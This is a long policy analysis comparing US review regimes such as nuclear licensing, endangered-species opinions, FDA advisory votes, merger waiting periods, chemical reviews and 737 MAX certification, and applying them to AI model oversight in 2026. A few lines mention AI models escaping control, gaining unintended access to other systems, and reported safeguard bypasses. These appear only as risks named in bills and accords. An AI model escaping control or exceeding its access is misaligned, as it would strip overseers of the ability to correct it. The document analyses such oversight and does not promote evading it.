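Critics of the NRC can point to how few reactors it has approved. Kemmerer was the first commercial reactor the agency had cleared for construction in nearly a decade, according to the NRC (2026). By the end of the 1960s, in contrast, American utilities were ordering large reactors and a major construction program was under way, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Long reviews are especially harmful to an industry that borrows heavily, because interest builds up while an unfinished or idle plant earns nothing. The quick reviews of 2026 also suggest that the NRC's earlier reviews took longer than necessary.

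Licensing was not the only obstacle. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose, which would have hurt any industry that builds large, slow projects. Dow and TVA now have their permits but have not committed to building. TVA is negotiating over who will share the costs, and Dow wants to know whether it can afford the plant. If licensing were the main obstacle, a permit should have made more difference. A critic could answer that safety rules are one reason reactors cost so much, and that both companies still face the risk of a second review.

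It is hard to measure how much licensing improved safety, because nobody can count accidents that did not happen. Three Mile Island had a licence, so licensing did not prevent every serious failure. But the containment building, which regulators required, kept most of the radioactive material inside, and no American commercial reactor has had as serious an accident since. Operators deserve some of the credit, because they had their own reasons to avoid destroying an expensive plant. After the accident, the NRC also tightened its emergency-planning rules, which then held up Shoreham.

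The critics' case is stronger against the order and length of the reviews than against the ban itself. Shoreham's owner lost so much because the decisive question came last, and the 2026 permits came quickly even though the ban had not changed. It will be easier to judge whether the new reviews are as careful as the old ones once companies apply to operate the plants.

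## Why can advice bind, and a mandatory review fail to stop anything?

A review can have more or less force than its legal label suggests. The outside experts who advise the NRC cannot veto a reactor, but they can make one harder to license. The opinions of US wildlife agencies are formally advice, yet other agencies almost always follow them. Boeing could not deliver its 737 MAX until the government approved it, and the government approved an aircraft with a deadly flaw. Four things explain much of this difference: whether anyone is liable for ignoring a finding, whether the public can see it, what happens if the reviewer stays silent, and whether the reviewer has the staff and independence to reach an adverse finding.

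### Advice backed by penalties

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that projects they carry out, fund or permit are unlikely to jeopardize a protected species' survival or ruin its critical habitat. An agency whose project is likely to harm such a species must formally consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service, which then issues a *biological opinion*. If the service finds jeopardy, the opinion must also describe any "reasonable and prudent alternatives" that would avoid it. The agency behind the project then decides whether and how to proceed, so on paper the opinion is only advice.

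In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court considered the effect of an agency's opinion rather than its label. The Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals that supplies water to farms in Oregon and California. In 1992 the Bureau told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. The Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardize the fish and proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs, which the Bureau agreed to maintain. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches, who stood to lose water, sued over the opinion. The government replied that the opinion had not caused their loss, because the final decision belonged to the Bureau.

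The Court unanimously disagreed. The Service issues, with its opinion, a statement of how much harm to the species it will allow and on what terms. An agency that keeps to those terms is exempt from the Act's ban on harming protected animals. The agency may reject the terms and go ahead, but then anyone who knowingly harms the fish risks civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, or criminal penalties including up to a year in prison. Justice Scalia wrote that the Service was well aware of the "virtually determinative effect" of its opinions. The government conceded that agencies very rarely defy a finding of jeopardy.

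The penalty is for harming the fish, which Congress had already banned, rather than for ignoring the advice. The opinion gives an agency a safe way to act despite the ban. An advisory finding about an AI model could work the same way only if the law already made someone responsible for harm the model caused.

Advice this powerful is also more likely to be challenged in court. The Court let the irrigators challenge the opinion even though their interest was in water for farming rather than in the fish. A reviewer whose advice nobody has to follow is much harder to sue, because plaintiffs have more trouble showing that the advice hurt anyone.

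Findings of jeopardy are rare, and they seldom end a project. Evans, Malcom and Li examined the National Marine Fisheries Service's records from 2000 to mid-2017 in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (2019). The agency found jeopardy in 72 of 4,934 formal consultations, or 1.5 percent, and every one of those projects could still go ahead if its backers adopted the alternatives. The law firm Nossaman, citing an earlier study, reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy only twice in 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015.

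These rates may be low because agencies redesign harmful projects before the opinion is written, knowing they would have to follow it, or because reviewers avoid a finding that would cause so much trouble. Both may happen, and it is impossible to tell from the counts which is more common.

### A committee that can set the opinion aside

In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Congress responded the same year by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", which can exempt a project from the Act. Its members include the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the Army and the heads of the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Ordinarily, someone must apply for the exemption, and the committee must consider factors such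 as whether the project has a reasonable alternative.

The committee had met only three times before 2026 and granted two exemptions, according to Brown (2026), in *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*. The first, in 1979, was for a dam that affected whooping cranes. The second, in 1992, allowed logging in the Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lives, but the request was later withdrawn.

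The law also says that the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Nobody had used this clause until March 13, 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked it for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that environmental lawsuits threatened domestic energy supplies during the war with Iran. Eighteen days later, all six members present voted for the exemption. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* reports that they said they had no discretion to do otherwise, and describes the exemption as broader than any the committee had considered before.

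The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded in its order that the usual application and standards do not apply when the Secretary makes such a finding. The exemption covers the whole federal offshore program in the Gulf for as long as the activities last. It removes the duty to consult, the rule against jeopardizing a species and the ban on harming protected animals. Government biologists think only about 50 Rice's whales remain, all in the Gulf, and a 2020 opinion had found that the program would jeopardize them.

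Lawyers disagree about how much protection is left. *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) told offshore companies that wildlife protections required under the Act would no longer be enforceable, though a separate law on marine mammals still applies. But the order says that the measures already described in the wildlife agencies' documents "shall continue to be implemented". This wording supports continued protection for the whales. It is less clear who could enforce it, now that harming a whale during these activities no longer violates the Act.

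The courts have not decided whether the exemption is lawful. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the latest biological opinion on the Gulf because the exemption had made the case moot. On November 23 another judge dismissed a suit against the exemption itself, ruling that only an appeals court may hear it. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) reports that this was the third such dismissal and that the Fifth Circuit has combined related cases.

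The ordinary procedure produced two exemptions in almost half a century, both for particular projects, while the shortcut exempted an entire regional industry in less than three weeks. An override for national security may well be necessary, but if one official's finding is enough to trigger it, the strength of the original review depends largely on that official's restraint.

### Advice that the FDA overruled

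The FDA faces no penalty for rejecting the advice of its advisory committees, panels made up mostly of outside experts who discuss a drug and usually vote on it in public. It follows their advice most of the time anyway. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA's later actions matched 88 percent of the votes.

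High agreement doesn't prove that the advisers changed many decisions. They may have predicted what the FDA would do, or the FDA may have chosen members who would agree with it. There is some evidence against the second explanation. About half of the voters at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021 were temporary members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. If the FDA had been choosing members for their agreement, the temporary members should have agreed with it much more often than the permanent ones. The majority of temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5 percent of cases, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members, and the difference was not statistically significant.

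A vote by the FDA's advisers against a new drug worked more like a delay than a bar. One year after such votes, 58 of 66 drugs were still unapproved. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that did not get a second vote. Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. Some of the later approvals followed new evidence, so they did not necessarily overrule the advisers. But the FDA seldom asked the advisers to review that evidence, and held a second vote on only eight new drugs. The advisers reversed an earlier negative vote on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight.

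The FDA rejected its advisers' advice much more clearly when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined more slowly, while the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

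The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. It granted accelerated approval based on the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain, a basis it had not asked the committee to vote on. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who was therefore not a detached observer of the dispute when he later helped write the study by Daval and colleagues.

Others who had to decide about the drug could still read the advisers' objections, which were public. Some large hospitals refused to give it. In April 2022 Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had already halved the original price of $56,000 a year, but few patients ever took the drug. In January 2024 the company announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

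Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so the committee's vote doesn't fully explain the outcome. Publicity still helped, because hospitals and an insurer could refuse to use or pay for what the FDA had approved. Nobody has to pay for a free AI model, so an adverse finding about one would have to influence others, such as the sites that distribute it.

An agency can also avoid the embarrassment of overruling its advisers by consulting them less. FDA drug committees met 50 times in 2012, but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the drop, although the committees could meet online. A reviewer that is free to decide when to ask for public advice may not ask for it in the hardest cases.

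### Merger law makes companies wait

American merger law does not let the competition agencies forbid a deal on their own authority. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, normally 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal.

Congress wanted the waiting period because merged companies are hard to separate. In 1957 the government sued over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company, but El Paso did not finish divesting it until 1974. The two had operated together for much of that time, and a court order could not give customers back the competition they had missed.

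An agency that needs more information can issue a *second request*, a demand for documents and data. This normally extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, and complying can take many months. Second requests are rare. In fiscal year 2022, the agencies issued them for 47 of about 3,150 reported deals. If the agency still objects when the wait ends, it must persuade a federal judge to stop the deal.

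An agency that must go to court to block a merger can still stop one without a ruling, because many companies give up before the judge decides. While they wait, loans and contracts expire, employees leave, and customers put off decisions. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later, when regulators abroad were also raising objections.

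A review that relies on the expense of waiting is weakest against the companies with the most money. Microsoft could afford to hold out for its purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard. In July 2023 a judge refused to halt the deal, and it closed that October. Before closing, Microsoft transferred some streaming rights to another company to satisfy the British regulator, which had blocked the original deal and could do so without a judge's permission.

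As with drug trials, the applicant can go ahead if the reviewer does not respond, which puts pressure on the reviewer. Some proposals for AI review have the same default. In merger law, the agency can at least sue later, and a court can order the company to sell what it bought. That remedy is poor, as El Paso's customers found, but it is better than any available after a developer publishes a model's weights.

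### New chemicals before and after 2016

Chemicals law offers the best comparison of the two defaults, because Congress changed what happens when the reviewer does not act but kept the same reviewer. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If the EPA took no action by the deadline, the company could start production.

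The company generally did not have to test the chemical first. The EPA could demand tests, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people would be exposed to large amounts of it. Such a risk was often hard to show without test results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. By then companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500.

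Since June 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before production can begin. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If the EPA has too little information to judge, or the chemical may be dangerous, it must issue an order that limits or forbids the chemical's use while the problem remains. The law still sets a 90-day deadline, but the company can no longer start production just because the EPA misses it. Instead, the EPA must refund the company's fee and finish the review.

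The amendment greatly increased the EPA's work. The agency says it used to make formal findings on about a fifth of submissions and now has to make them on all. The amendment also took effect immediately, so reviewers had to apply the new test to notices already under review. By early 2017 the backlog had grown to about 600 cases, roughly twice the usual number. The agency reduced it that year, but delays continued. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days.

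Chemical companies complain that the delays keep safer products off the market while older ones stay on sale. The objection is serious because the law treats a new chemical more strictly than many existing ones. Environmental groups reply that under the old rule, most new chemicals went into use without anyone having formally found them safe enough. Both problems result from having too few reviewers. When the EPA fell behind before 2016, the public bore the risk of chemicals the agency had not properly examined, whereas now companies have to wait, including those whose chemicals are harmless.

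Fee refunds have not been enough to make the EPA finish its reviews on time. Changing the default determined who would be harmed by a slow review, but it did not give the agency the toxicologists it needed to work faster.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the air. The software relied on only one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

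The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking for its certificates to a manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays and manages them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees in these roles reported undue pressure.

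Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. The company admitted in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. As a result, nobody at the FAA made an adverse finding about MCAS before the launch. The ban on uncertified aircraft still applied, but it could not stop a danger that the reviewers had not recognized.

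After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and others had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The FAA could correct its decision this late because it could still reach every aircraft and its operator.

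Defenders of delegation point out that the FAA has used it for decades, during which American air travel became extremely safe, and that the agency could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Some delegation is probably unavoidable. Congress kept it in its 2020 reforms, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. A developer's tests of its own AI model raise the same difficulty, because the people who know the product best work for the company that wants to release it.

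Consultations under the Endangered Species Act offer a rare measure of how much an outside reviewer adds. Evans and colleagues compared the harm that the agencies behind projects expected with the harm that the National Marine Fisheries Service found. The two agreed 79 percent of the time. When they differed, the agency had underestimated the harm in 71 percent of cases. In 22 consultations, the agency expected no significant harm to a species that the Service then found the project would jeopardize.

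The figures measure disagreement with the Service rather than proven error, because the authors assumed that the Service was right. The authors also worked for or had links to Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Self-interest doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the Army Corps of Engineers, which consulted the Service most often, tended to overestimate harm. Still, if agencies had cleared their own projects, nobody would have examined those 22 closely.

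Independence helps little if a reviewer has no time to read the file. *Same law, diverging practice* (Evansen, Li and Malcom, 2020) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service met a 135-day limit in 80 percent of formal consultations, while the National Marine Fisheries Service did so in only 30 percent. The Fish and Wildlife Service had far more consultations to handle on similar funding, and its documents were less complete in a scored sample of consultations on sea turtles in Florida. For some smaller projects, one of its Florida offices wrote no analysis and just put an approval sticker on the request, which cleared the project as a full written review would have.

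## What legal effect do AI rules and bills give an adverse finding now?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. The government's testing program is voluntary, and officials have told companies that it excludes open-weight models. Yet in June the government used an export-control order to shut off two hosted models. Three proposals in Congress would give it explicit power to stop a dangerous model.

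### A voluntary review that leaves out open weights

The main federal policy is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, which may be well before the public one.

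An adverse finding under the order is only advisory, and the order gives nobody the power to stop a release. Its section on frontier models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a late or careless review. The classified test measures only hacking ability and not, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

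The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so most of what is known comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, cited in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible for review by a group of officials from across the administration. Testing a nearly finished model tells reviewers more about what the public will get, but objections then come after the developer has spent most of the money, as happened at Shoreham.

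Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported the exclusion of open weights on August 4. The executive order does not distinguish between open and hosted models, so the framework introduced the exclusion. One explanation is that the framework depends on cooperation, and the best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have no reason to cooperate. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is a fair reason not to expect Chinese companies to submit their models, but it does not explain why the government would decline to test an American open-weight model, such as a successor to gpt-oss, if its developer were willing to submit it.

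As a result, the government reviews only the models that a developer could withdraw after a mistake. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported on September 10 that the framework's text had not been published. It was still unpublished a month later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, a company outside the briefings cannot tell what would count as an adverse finding or how to respond to one.

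### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed a stricter system in June. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. This review would be compulsory, like environmental review, but CAISI could not block a release the way the FDA can put a clinical trial on hold. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as a trial sponsor can when the FDA does not respond in time.

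*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Chemicals law before 2016 had the same weakness. The paper also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

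OpenAI's blueprint would hold developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that had completed the testing, but it states this only as a principle and does not work out a standard. Liability would have to give CAISI's advice the force that penalties give to biological opinions, so it is the most important part of the proposal as well as the least developed. If the scheme covered open-weight models, a developer could publish one the day after the deadline, whatever CAISI had found.

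State laws rely mainly on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. The state does not approve models, but a developer that has promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk can face a civil penalty for breaking that promise. An adverse finding therefore binds a company roughly as far as its own framework does, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The law covers open-weight models because it applies to models that other people can copy and modify.

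New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related laws. Congress has considered a national version in a draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares this draft with the California and New York laws. The draft would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, whereas California and New York use a revenue test only for their category of "large" developers. The difference could matter for open weights, because a well-funded start-up may publish a capable model long before it earns much from it.

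### The order that shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes it as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models because the government had ordered it to suspend access by anyone who was not a US national. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. US nationals could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

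The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reconstructs the case from Anthropic's account and press reports. Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities. It said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass safeguards against misuse. It objected that these weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models.

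That objection concerns marginal risk. Shutting off Fable 5 protects nobody if people can get the same help from a rival's model. The government could have replied that the same weakness is more dangerous in a more capable model, but it made no public reply, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Its silence also encouraged some observers to suspect that it was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

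The order's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued it. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such notices, called "is-informed" letters, to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security describes the use of this power as familiar but the breadth of the order as unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

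A licence requirement is prohibitive in form, but in practice the order was suspensive. The government lifted it on June 30, after 18 days, much sooner than the FDA lifted its holds on Intellia's gene-editing trials.

But Intellia had better legal protection, because the FDA must explain a hold and answer the sponsor's reply by fixed deadlines. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain what threat it saw, what would resolve it, and whether other companies' models faced the same restrictions, but nothing required the department to answer publicly. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could bring a constitutional claim but not the ordinary complaint that an agency acted arbitrarily.

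The order worked because Anthropic hosted both models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, the order could not have recalled the copies that people had downloaded by June 12, many of which would have been outside the reach of American law. There is also a legal obstacle, because export rules generally do not cover software that anyone may freely obtain. The Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind, controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights.

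A similar order would be useful against an open-weight model only if it came before publication, when it would also raise free speech questions. Officials would need to know about the danger by then, but the federal framework has not tested open-weight models since August.

### Does the White House approve releases?

On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company acted under pressure from the administration. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had begun deciding which companies and institutions could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves, through their cybersecurity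 programs. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

Critics on both the left and the right reject that description. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order set up an involuntary system of preapproval and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also counts both models as cases in which the government used the voluntary system to shape a release.

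If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the Fable 5 case is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the government stopped the model under export law and could have done so without the June order. GPT-5.6 is the better example because the company changed its plans in response to a request. The two cases are still connected, because after June 12 every American developer knew that the Commerce Department could make it shut off a model within a day. A request from an official with that power is hard to refuse. One source told Axios that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

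According to a separate, more relaxed Just Security analysis of the June order, the administration could not lawfully require preclearance without a statute, the order invoked none, and the courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is probably right about a formal permit system but less reassuring about informal requests, because a company that has agreed to a request has no order to challenge, and an 18-day suspension may end before a lawsuit gets far.

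The White House seems to control early access to some hosted models, but the only evidence is two cases and anonymous accounts of what officials now decide. Nobody has shown that it has a general veto over public releases, and it has no comparable practice for open weights.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which works through pledges. On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump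 plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of AI models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

In December the six companies agreed to dates for five commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain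 voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. They do not require anyone's approval for a release or attach any consequence to an auditor's adverse finding. They also do not mention open weights, although OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia have all published open-weight models.

### Three proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious proposals on frontier AI are before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in what a developer must do before the government steps in.

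The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the least. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the July version, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed *independent verification organization* to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

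A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk cannot stop the model itself, but has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions.

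A developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Breaking an order can bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes.

These rules resemble a clinical hold but favor the developer in two ways. A hold lasts until the FDA lifts it, whereas a FRONTIER order lapses unless the Secretary renews it. The bill's summary also describes no waiting period before launch, so a developer may release a model whenever no order is in force. If the model is open-weight, an order issued even a day after publication comes too late to prevent the release.

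The July text covers open weights, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". The bill also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that released the weights of a model it already hosted would have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks. It could publish the report at the same time as the weights, so nobody would have time to act on the report before the release.

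The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", which it defines as a general-purpose AI model. In a dispute over open weights, a developer therefore could not qualify for the exclusion just by comparing its model with other open-weight models, as was done for gpt-oss.

The other definition concerns derivative models, and it adds the computing used in the original training to that used in later fine-tuning. Read literally, it might make someone who slightly alters a published frontier model a frontier developer who has to publish a report on it. The heavier duties would apply only to large companies, and the regulator would have 180 days to write rules on which modifications count.

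The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another export-control order like the June 12 one if the government cited such a risk, but it might not if the government cited a lesser danger.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since introduced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The July bill barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, and FRONTIER remains the only one without binding federal safety standards.

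Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have prohibitive effect because developers of advanced models would need approval before release. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The comparison is loose, since the administration does not test open-weight models and denies that it approves releases. A requirement for approval before release would naturally cover publishing weights unless Congress exempted it.

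The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines suspensive and prohibitive effects. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.

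*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces a legislative outline that includes civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. Her remark suggests that the developer would carry the burden of proof, as a drug company does. Testing before internal use would also help with open-weight models, because evaluators would see the model while the company still held the only copies.

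The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the act's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the main rules would begin in mid-2028. Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three but calls this delay its biggest problem.

Congress has failed to act on similar ideas before. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before they could go on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

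On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The newer proposals are more detailed, but only SAFE has formal backing from both parties, and it is still a draft.

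### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before launch either. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, tell the developer to reduce a risk, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

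An adverse finding by the Commission can therefore have suspensive effect, but usually after the model is on the market. The act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models are not exempt. The Commission could order the developer of such a model to stop offering it in Europe or to recall it, but the developer could not carry out a recall.

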